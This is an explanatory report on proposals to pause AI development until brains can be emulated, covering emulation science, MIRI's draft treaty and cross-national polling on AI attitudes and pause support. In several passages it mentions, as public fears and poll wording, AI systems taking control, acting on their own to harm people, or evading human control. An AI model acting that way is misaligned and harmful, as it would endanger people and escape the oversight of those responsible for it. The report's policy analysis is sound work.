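# Cross-national differences in acceptance of AI pauses and mind uploading

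## What would it mean to pause AI until brains can be emulated?

An AI pause is a temporary stop to developing artificial intelligence beyond some level of capability. Whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. A few people who fear advanced AI have proposed combining the two. Governments would halt AI development before anyone builds superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Scientists would use the time to make people more intelligent, perhaps by copying human minds onto computers, and those people would work out how to build superintelligence safely.

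The plan would need cooperation from most of the world, above all from the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading AI systems. Pollsters have asked many people about AI but very few about copying minds. Support for a pause doesn't necessarily mean support for the whole plan, because agreeing to pause AI is very different from agreeing to copy minds.

### Emulation and uploading

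*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent survey of the science. It defines a simulation as a system that only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs, down to a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could generate convincing new entries, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, its answer would probably be made up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would hold the trace of the memory itself, or report that there was none.

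To build an emulation, researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living brain. After death, they map its wiring, a process that destroys the brain. They fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices and trace each neuron through the images to produce a map called a connectome. Finally, they build a computer model with that wiring and adjust its settings until the digital neurons fire as the real ones did.

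Mind uploading is whole brain emulation of a person, seen as copying or moving that person's mind to a computer. This is an interpretation, because even if a model reproduced everything a brain does, people could still disagree about whether the person had survived or whether the model felt anything. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their report. Somebody can therefore welcome emulation as a way to study brain diseases and still think of uploading as dying and leaving an accurate copy behind.

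### What people mean by a pause

"Pause" can refer to very different policies. The mildest is a slowdown in development, such as one caused by requiring companies to pass safety tests before each release.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called for governments to step in only if the companies did not act quickly, and the laboratories carried on with their training.

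The institute's next big statement, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no end date. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, which is one sentence long. The prohibition would be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be done safely and under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". These conditions might take two years to meet, or might never be met. Neither concerns brains, and ordinary safety research could satisfy the scientific one.

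The signatories were an odd mixture that included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, five Nobel laureates and Mike Mullen, once America's top military officer. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* emphasizes their political range, from the right-wing broadcasters Bannon and Glenn Beck to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Most of the people named in the institute's announcement come from North America and Europe. The signatories may also have understood the proposal differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

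The kind of moratorium that matters for emulation is a pause that governments agree on and enforce on developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a detailed draft of one. MIRI is a US nonprofit that has studied the dangers of AI since about 2003. The draft treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so companies had already passed the proposed limit by 2025.

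To enforce the pause, the treaty would first require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a facility open to inspectors. It would also outlaw research into better general AI methods, but people could keep using existing AI and developing narrow tools such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades". They suggest lifting it once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has had years of success and governments have strong controls on misuse.

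### From a halt to smarter humans

The clearest link between a halt and emulation is in MIRI's strategy statement of January 2024. MIRI (2024) announced that it had little hope of alignment research succeeding in time and would put its main effort into persuading governments to halt AI development. According to a footnote, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think that people should leave technical alignment alone while humanity remains "at its current level of cognitive ability". They want people to pursue "human cognitive enhancement (e.g., via uploading)" first and leave alignment to the resulting "smarter (trans)humans". Hopes vary within MIRI, according to the same footnote, so this is not quite the institute's policy.

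Soares's second reason for preferring emulation is that regulators would find it hard to judge when AI had become safe enough to resume. Soares thinks emulation is far less risky and that anyone could tell more easily whether it had worked. On this view, the halt is meant to be temporary. MIRI wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence.

*Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page in the online supplement (MIRI, 2025) to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that smarter humans would have a better chance of solving alignment. On this account, the problem is solvable in principle, but human researchers are too easily fooled by their own ideas, much as alchemists were sure they were about to make gold. An AI capable of solving it for them would already be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. Humans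 with somewhat better minds would keep ordinary human motives and might learn to notice when they were fooling themselves.

The argument depends heavily on that claim about motives. The claim seems reasonable for people one or two steps beyond Einstein, which is the most the supplement proposes, though it acknowledges that readers may still worry about a power grab by the enhanced group. The claim is less certain for an uploaded person, because small errors in how the model changes with experience might not show in an afternoon's conversation but could matter a great deal after a year of work.

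MIRI's later writing still calls for a halt but says much less about uploading. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) speaks of braking AI development "for a very long time", long enough to find some realistic way forward. The 2025 supplement does not mention uploading. It presents enhancement through biotechnology as the most promising of several things to try after a shutdown, but calls the chances of success very uncertain. It is therefore an overstatement to call emulation the settled aim of the people campaigning for a halt.

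The treaty text might even hinder emulation. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines AI as "a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning" or action in the world, a definition the paper acknowledges may be too broad. On a plain reading, it covers an emulated human, and an upload with greatly increased intelligence could count as the superintelligence that the treaty prohibits. Governments that wanted to use emulation to end a moratorium would probably have to add an exception for it.

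### How far off emulation is

The best results so far come from fruit flies. In 2024 a group at Berkeley published a model with the wiring of all of a fly's roughly 140,000 brain neurons. When the group fed sugar signals into the digital taste neurons, activity spread roughly as it does in a real fly, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. Schons adds in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that most of the virtual brain was switched off so as not to interfere. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems put a replica of a fly's brain into a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. According to *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a post on Nexithon Technologies' company blog, the replica cannot form a memory because the model has no rules for changing its connections.

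In September 2026, after the release of a new map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, programmers posted video memes of virtual flies playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026) looked for the code and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies" and that most of the demonstrations do not run the full loop from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one track and made little use of what it saw.

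There is much less for humans. Schons describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in Shanghai that simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120th of normal speed, so simulating about five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. But the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, so by the definitions above this was a very large simulation rather than an emulation.

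Mapping a brain's real wiring is expensive. The first connectome of a worm, in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron. The cost is now around $100 per neuron in small animals, but in rodents proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report's findings, gives budget thresholds of $1 billion for a complete mouse map and $100 billion for a human one. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so the cost would have to fall to roughly $14 per neuron to meet the first threshold. For a human it would have to fall to a little over $1, which the report's trend line approaches by 2030. A mouse map may need less than $1 billion, since Schons sees a path to a complete one in about five years for $100 million.

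A wiring map is not enough to emulate a brain, though. The report's main finding is that the chief barrier is a lack of experimental data, more than hardware or algorithms. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and scientists have had its connectome for forty years, yet nobody has emulated it faithfully. The best recordings cover about half of its neurons for a few minutes while the worm is held still. The problem is worse in mammals, because no known method can record every neuron in a large brain. Researchers would have to infer how the neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, an approach Schons calls speculative.

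Schons, who led the 2025 report, gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. It could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. The lower cost assumes that scanning gets cheaper, since Schons estimates that a first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion with current equipment. Better AI would speed up some of the work, but Schons doubts that it can speed up the chemistry and microscopy much. Money might help more, because fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

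These dates are for a model of a generic human brain, pieced together from many donors' data. Modelling one particular person, with that person's memories and character, is harder, and Schons gives no date for it. Yet the plan needs models of particular people, or at least of people whose judgement others have reason to trust.

### Why the pause would have to be long

If AI development continues, emulation will almost certainly arrive too late to affect how superintelligence turns out. It would also be more expensive than ordinary AI. Schons estimates that a simple human-scale model would need about 20,000 graphics processors and still run slowly, while the same chips could run many copies of an ordinary AI system. Emulating a researcher makes sense where the cheaper alternative is banned, so emulation matters for AI safety mainly if a moratorium holds until emulations are ready. The 2025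 supplement takes a similar view of enhancement by biotechnology, which it does not expect to be able to run alongside an AI race.

A six-month pause would be too short for this purpose. Counting from 2026, the pause would have to last more than twenty years on Schons's optimistic date, and about seventy at the pessimistic end of the range. Once the new minds existed, these enhanced researchers would need further years or decades to solve alignment, according to the supplement.

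A pause that long also has to be stricter than a short one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given AI capability by a factor of three each year, or about 59,000 over ten years. If research continued at that pace, a training run far below the legal limit on computation would eventually produce what the limit was meant to prevent, on machines too small and too common to inspect. Governments could allow algorithm research during a six-month pause, but over twenty years they would have to suppress it, through at least five US presidential elections.

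### Three kinds of acceptance

People who ask whether the public "accepts" all this can mean three separate things.

One is approval of a technology, the judgement that uploading or advanced AI is good, or at least not wrong. Researchers measure it by asking people whether uploading is morally acceptable, or whether AI will do more good than harm.

People can tolerate a moratorium if they are willing to live under it, whatever they think of the technology or the campaigners' reasons. The 2025 supplement relies on this when it invites opponents of human enhancement to help shut down frontier AI first and argue about enhancement afterwards. A devout voter who finds uploading repugnant could accept that offer, as could a trade unionist who worries about jobs and has never heard of emulation. Both would sincerely support a halt, but a pollster couldn't infer from their support what they want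 the time used for.

Government consent is a separate matter, because officials must decide to sign an agreement, enforce it at home and let foreigners check compliance. Polls can put pressure on officials but can't substitute for their decision. The consent of some governments also matters far more than that of others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. Their proposed treaty therefore starts with a two-member council, the United States and China, and either can veto its decisions. They judged that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

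## Which countries are hopeful about AI and which are worried?

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI, while Chinese respondents are among the most excited. Their two countries matter most to a moratorium. Opinion elsewhere is harder to determine, partly because pollsters have asked different kinds of people different questions.

### What the big surveys found

Gallup's results are the most positive. It plans to cover 140 countries and published the first 37 in September 2026. In 34 of them, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). Among people who had heard of AI, majorities in 25 countries expected it to improve their daily lives, and majorities in 18 expected it to be good for their country. The United States, Egypt and Palestine were the three countries where positive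 feelings were not more common than negative ones (Gault, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, 2026).

*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported high levels of worry in Western countries. The Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta ranked near the top for worry. Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, had not yet seen results for Germany or France.

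Surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, found more worry. For *How People Around the World View AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited. Israel and South Korea were the only countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) draws on Pew's newer survey of 37 countries and reports that concern has grown in some places and is especially widespread in high-income countries.

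Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026. Americans and Canadians were the most likely to expect AI to make society worse on balance, followed by the French, the British and the Germans, as GZERO Media (2026) reported. Nigerians were the most hopeful, ahead of people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

In the polling company Ipsos's 2025 AI Monitor, China and Indonesia had the highest shares of people excited about AI products, and fewer than half in either country were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. Ipsos's own reports may not include the Chinese answers, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) does. Neither Public First nor Pew's 2025 team polled in China, and Gault does not say whether China was among Gallup's 37 countries.

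The 2026 edition of the Ipsos monitor covers 32 countries. According to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans think AI's effect on society today is negative and 10% think it is positive, while most call it mixed. People in the United States, Canada, Australia and Great Britain are more nervous and less excited about AI than people in other countries.

National attitudes toward AI can shift. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 9 in China, according to Stanford HAI. In India, nervousness about AI rose by 14 points in a single year.

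### Why the surveys seem to disagree

Much of the gap between Gallup's and Pew's results comes from how they word the question. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement and offers a middle answer. Gallup tested a similar choice between "hopeful" and "worried" on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that many of them refused to choose. One Indian woman called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup therefore switched to separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling, so the same person can report being both happy and worried. As a result, Britain can rank near the top for worry in Gallup's survey without being one of the three countries where negative feelings outweigh positive ones.

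Ipsos also measures excitement and nervousness separately. *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (Ipsos, 2025) reports averages across 30 countries of 52% excited and 53% nervous, so some people must have been both.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality surveys and found that more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively in every one. The percentages vary with the wording of the question. In the latest Pew figures, 52% of Americans are mainly concerned, 9% are mainly excited, and 37% chose the middle answer.

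Results for Brazil are mixed. In Pew's survey, 48% of Brazilians were mainly concerned about AI, close to the American figure, but Public First placed Brazil among its most hopeful countries. The two pollsters ran their surveys about a year apart and asked about different things. A person can dislike the growing presence of AI in daily life and still expect society to benefit from it.

Survey results also depend on who is asked. Pew interviewed people by phone in most of the richer countries and in person in ten others, including India, Nigeria and Brazil. Online panels are cheaper, but in poorer countries they tend to miss people who are older, rural or less educated. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on a large online survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, in which over 80% of Indian employees regularly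 used AI at work. In Pew's face-to-face interviews, fewer than half of Indian adults had heard even a little about AI. Employees are not typical of all adults, but a gap that wide must be partly due to who answers online surveys. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerians in the Melbourne survey were also unusually urban and well educated.

Gallup's survey has a milder version of the same problem, because its interviewers skip the attitude questions for anyone who has not heard of AI, about a fifth of adults in the median country. In a country with low awareness, a hopeful majority may therefore be a majority only of the people who have heard of AI. Those people may also mean different things by the term. Most of the people Lau and Nugroho interviewed thought of chatbots, and some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as the word for all AI.

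### Choosing between safety and innovation

Feelings about AI are a poor guide to the policies people want, since a nervous person may want new rules or simply better products. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, instead asked people to choose between policies. The survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults for the study in December 2025, at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

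The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random, to measure how much each feature matters. Every respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Before each group of three pairs, respondents read a short text that gave equal space to benefits and risks. They then picked one proposal from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale.

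Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals (about 56% to 44%). This understates the preference a little, because in roughly 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. Where the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time, judging from these figures. Respondents also preferred government rules to company rules and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were only about a quarter as large.

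People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly, leaned further towards safety. Left-right ideology made no difference. Respondents with high incomes, good education and professional jobs leaned less towards safety.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If Chinese respondents had no preference, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time, and the usual cut-off is 5%. The result is significant without the survey weights, which adjust each sample to match the country's mix of ages, sexes and education levels. A weak Chinese preference for safety is therefore more likely than none, but a strong one is unlikely because the estimate rests on more than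 18,000 paired choices.

People in five of the seven countries favoured international regulation of AI. The two leading AI powers were again exceptions, as Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans showed no clear preference.

The table combines these results with the 2025 Pew figures from Poushter and colleagues. Support for regulation is the average response, from 1 to 7, to the statement that AI requires regulation. A dash means the researchers did not survey that country.

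| Country | Mainly concerned (Pew) | Mainly excited (Pew) | Support for regulation | Safety over innovation | Preferred level of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | 5.40 | Strong | No clear preference |
| China | – | – | 5.59 | Not significant | National |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 13% | 5.54 | Strong | International |
| Germany | 29% | 17% | 5.30 | Strong | International |
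| France | 35% | 15% | – | – | – |
| Japan | 28% | 16% | – | – | – |
| India | 19% | 16% | 4.77 | Modest | International |

The Indian results deserve some caution. The online sample contained few people with little schooling, so Lundgren and Tallberg weighted some respondents about 17 times as heavily as the average. By a common rule of thumb, which divides the sample size by one plus the variance of the weights, the 2,060 Indian respondents provide about as much information as 300 equally weighted ones. In their supplement, they class both the Indian and Chinese preferences for safety as just short of statistical significance when weighted. More than half of the Indian sample also failed a demanding attention check, as did about two-fifths of respondents overall. Dropping those who failed made the general preferences slightly stronger. The Chinese sample needed much lighter weighting, but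 Chinese online panels share the general bias of such panels, and people there may not answer freely.

### Why do countries differ?

National income, the usual explanation, accounts for less of the difference between countries than one might expect. In the 2025 Pew figures, the median share of people mainly concerned about AI is 36% across sixteen rich countries and 31% across nine middle-income ones, and the median share mainly excited is about 16% in both groups. South Korea, a rich country, had the smallest share of worried people, while Brazilians were far more worried than Germans or Japanese. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* describes a split among rich Western countries that income cannot explain. In that polling, 66% of Britons and Australians expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, compared with 45% in the country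 with the lowest figure.

People's economic expectations may matter more to their views of AI than their current wealth. Ipsos found that excitement about AI seemed to go with economic outlook, and Americans were the most likely of all 32 publics in its 2026 survey to think AI would make their economy worse. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care less about safety because they want growth through technology. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. Expecting AI to damage the economy is also a form of pessimism about AI, so it can't explain much of that pessimism. And India's 14-point rise in nervousness happened too fast for its growth prospects to be the main cause.

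Differences in trust in government match some of the differences in how hopeful or worried countries are about AI. In data collected by Stanford HAI, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country, compared with 81% of people in Singapore. When Pew asked about regulating AI "effectively", 44% of people in the United States and 89% in India trusted their government to do so. Greeks trusted their government least in the Pew survey, at 22%, and were nearly as worried as Americans. Ipsos attributes American pessimism partly to widespread distrust and a belief that the economy favours the rich and powerful.

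But liking AI could instead make people more relaxed about who regulates it. Trust also depends on who is in power. In the United States, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted their country to regulate AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between an individual's trust in government and support for regulating AI. Distrust may make people more pessimistic about AI without changing how much regulation they want.

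Gallup found that people who used AI often generally trusted it more and worried about it less, although Diego-Rosell told Gault that nobody knows whether use builds trust or trust encourages use. Gillespie and colleagues report that people in emerging economies say they have more AI training and literacy than people in advanced ones, which might help explain why they are more comfortable with AI.

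Familiarity with AI does not seem to be enough to reassure people. In Gallup's data, positive feelings rose with adoption, but Americans remained negative despite their familiarity with AI, and people in several wealthy countries with many daily users were unusually worried about the future. Stanford HAI also finds that AI use across whole populations rises with income, whereas the Melbourne survey of employees found more use in emerging economies.

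A country's position in the AI race explains even less about hope, since the two leaders, the United States and China, are at opposite ends of the range from hope to worry. It may explain more about attitudes to international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare the lukewarm response to such rules in the two leading powers to trade and environmental politics, where people's views also follow their country's competitive position. However, this comparison rests on only two countries, and their responses differed. Which country is ahead is also open to dispute. In 11 of the 15 countries that Public First polled, clear majorities believed China had overtaken the United States, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

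Economic expectations and trust in government fit the broad pattern best, but there is little evidence that either causes it. The two are also hard to separate, because countries such as India and Singapore have both a hopeful public and a trusted government.

### Why worry is not support for a pause

People who want AI regulated may not want its development stopped, and China is the clearest example. Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those of any other country that AI requires regulation, yet their preference for safety over innovation was the hardest to detect. Someone can want strict rules on deepfakes or hiring software and still want the country's laboratories to move as fast as they can.

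Lundgren and Tallberg did not give respondents the option of halting AI development. Each proposal concerned the use of AI in workplaces, policing or warfare, and even proposals focused on innovation scored above the midpoint of the rating scale on average. Preferring safety in this study means wanting protection from harm, which governments could provide while companies kept training larger models.

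Responses also depend on the options a question offers. Ipsos and Google asked people in 19 countries whether advancing science, medicine and other fields mattered more than protecting industries through regulation. On average, 58% chose advancing science and 41% chose protection, according to Stanford HAI's report. Protecting industries is a much less attractive option than "safety against AI harms". Support for a pause might similarly depend on whether a poll described it as slowing medical progress or protecting people from catastrophe.

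People also worry about different things. In Ipsos' 2026 survey, majorities of Americans were pessimistic about disinformation and jobs, problems that a government might tackle with labelling rules or unemployment benefits. GZERO Media reported that many respondents to the Public First poll were anxious about a larger danger, AI taking control, and one South African told Gallup's interviewers that "This thing is gonna kill us". But general questions about concern and excitement do not distinguish these people from those who dislike chatbots in customer service.

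People can also be hopeful about AI without opposing a halt. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI, so those who are happy with it might lose little that they value today. In India, where 89% trust their country to regulate AI effectively, people might well accept a halt if their government recommended it, though none of these surveys tested that.

A moratorium would also require people to accept rules made with other countries. The American and Chinese publics, whose governments matter most, were the only ones that showed no preference for international regulation. Respondents across the seven countries favoured international rules more clearly for warfare, where one country's choices most obviously endanger another, and a campaign that presented superintelligence as a similar danger might benefit from that. It would still face a problem of trust, because the draft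 treaty would begin with a council of only the United States and China. In the median country in the 2025 Pew survey, 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China, compared with 53% for the European Union.

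## Where do people want AI slowed or halted?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and majorities support a pause when a pollster describes one by itself. When the pollster offers strict safety rules as an alternative, most people choose the rules. Pollsters have asked Britons fewer questions, but their answers look similar. In China, about a third of respondents in two unrepresentative surveys from 2023 and 2024 supported a pause.

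### Is AI moving too fast?

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research institute, surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

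Two other pollsters had asked nearly the same question earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) draws on a February survey, and Blue Rose Research (2026) questioned 6,594 people through online panels in March.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
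| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The AP-NORC figures add up to 99%, so almost no one can have answered "not sure". The pollster probably didn't offer that option, so it's risky to read the rise in "too slow" from 2% to 8% as a trend. In May, 71% of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll answered "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The spread from 57% to 71% within a few months probably reflects the pollsters' methods more than changing opinion.

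In a Fox News poll, six in ten voters said the *use* of AI was moving too quickly, according to Bevan (2026) in *To AI or Not To AI?*. A person can think employers and schools are adopting chatbots too fast without having any view on whether laboratories should train larger models.

People can think AI is moving too fast without supporting a particular policy. In a March 2026 Ipsos survey cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, while 76% felt that people need to keep up with its advance. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% agreed with both.

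CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The same fear motivates many campaigners for a halt.

### Support for a pause in American polls

YouGov asked Americans about the pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023 and found 58% to 61% in favour, depending on the wording, and 19% to 23% against. Rethink Priorities, a research group, repeated the question but told people that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter instead of more than 1,000. It found 51% in favour and 25% against. Some of the drop may come from this change in wording, since the number of signatories could itself persuade people, but the two samples also differed. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, present these results alongside their own poll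 of Chinese students.

Several later polls measured support for an open-ended halt. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter. The institute's report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe.

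A separate question in the same poll asked about superhuman AI, which the pollsters defined much as others define superintelligence. Again, 64% opposed building it under present conditions. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), this included 30% of adults who thought nobody should ever develop it and about 34% who would allow it once scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only the latter group's view fits the plan of pausing AI until enhanced humans can build superintelligence safely, since the former group opposes ever building it.

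Survey respondents read a list of things superhuman AI might do, including designing better AI systems, and a statement that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. When they then rated reasons for and against building it, 67% said that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to do so, and 58% said the same of ending disease, aging and death. But 66% said that the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to. If the survey asked the policy questions in the order used in the published report, people gave their opinion of a pause just after thinking about extinction, which few of them normally do.

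People in this survey could also support several policies at once. While 64% supported the immediate pause, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, so at least 37% must have supported both. These two policies are compatible if the pause comes first. Responses from people who work in AI are harder to explain, because 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, the group's most popular option, so some must have supported both. When people support a policy in a list like this, they seem to mean only that it sounds reasonable, not that they prefer it.

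An AI pause was not one of the three most popular approaches in the full sample, but it reached the top three among women, people without a college degree, people with household incomes below $50,000, and people who had never used AI tools. People who knew more about what AI can already do worried more about its risks, but the policy they favoured most was testing AI the way pharmaceuticals are tested.

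In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal body had set rules. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans, an unusually small gap between the parties for such a drastic policy.

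The Data for Progress question combined a temporary pause and a permanent ban, so voters who supported only one had to accept or reject both. A permanent ban would also go further than MIRI's proposed halt, which is meant to end.

### Rules or a ban?

The clearest evidence on wording comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, a US group that generally favours regulating AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 through online panels that anyone could join, and made them choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe.

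Support for the ban depended heavily on the alternative. Voters chose the ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%, but rejected it by 66% to 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. The institute concludes that people who chose the ban in the first pairing were mostly refusing to leave AI unregulated.

Voters preferred banning data centres locally to allowing them without AI rules, by 57% to 21%. When the survey attached safety, security and job protections to the data centres, support for the ban fell to 38% and 47% chose to allow them.

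These results cast doubt on the 64% support for an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's poll. That pause resembles the AI Policy Institute's ban, since both would last until someone had shown advanced AI to be safe. But the Future of Life Institute's respondents could support both a pause and strict regulation, whereas the AI Policy Institute's respondents could choose only one.

However, the 21% figure may understate how many people would accept a halt. The standards in the AI Policy Institute's question would require guardrails to prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. Anyone who believed these would work had little reason to choose a ban. Campaigners for a halt argue that nobody yet knows how to build guardrails that would hold for a superintelligence. Voters who came to agree would face something closer to a choice between a ban and nothing.

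Another result from the same survey supports this reading. When the institute asked whether companies should refrain from building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed. Taken literally, this is a conditional ban on superintelligence. It is narrower than the ban that was less popular than safety standards, because companies could still improve their models up to human level. Agree-or-disagree questions also tend to attract agreement, and this one included no drawbacks.

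MIRI's draft treaty sets a low limit on computation, so it is closer to the broad ban than the narrow one. Voters who want to stop superintelligence might be surprised that the treaty would also stop the AI models due next year.

Other polls asked people to choose between speed and care. In a Harris poll reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted companies to go quickly and accept mistakes. The mention of mistakes probably made the fast option less appealing, and companies would keep building AI under either option. The result is good evidence that Americans would tolerate delay, but little evidence of whether they would tolerate a halt.

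Poll questions also differed by sponsor. Most of the polls that found majorities for a pause or a ban came from organizations that want governments to restrict AI, or used a progressive pollster's wording to ask about a bill. The main exception is YouGov's 2023 poll, which asked about a much milder proposal. News organizations and Pew mostly asked about the pace of AI development. This pattern doesn't make the sponsored results false, and the AI Policy Institute published one that is awkward for anyone campaigning for a ban.

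### Britain and continental Europe

Responses to British polls also depend on wording. In early 2025 YouGov surveyed Britons for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, Perrigo (2025) presented the results as evidence that the public wanted far stricter rules than its government did. The technology site BGR reports that 60% supported a ban on developing smarter-than-human AI, and 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

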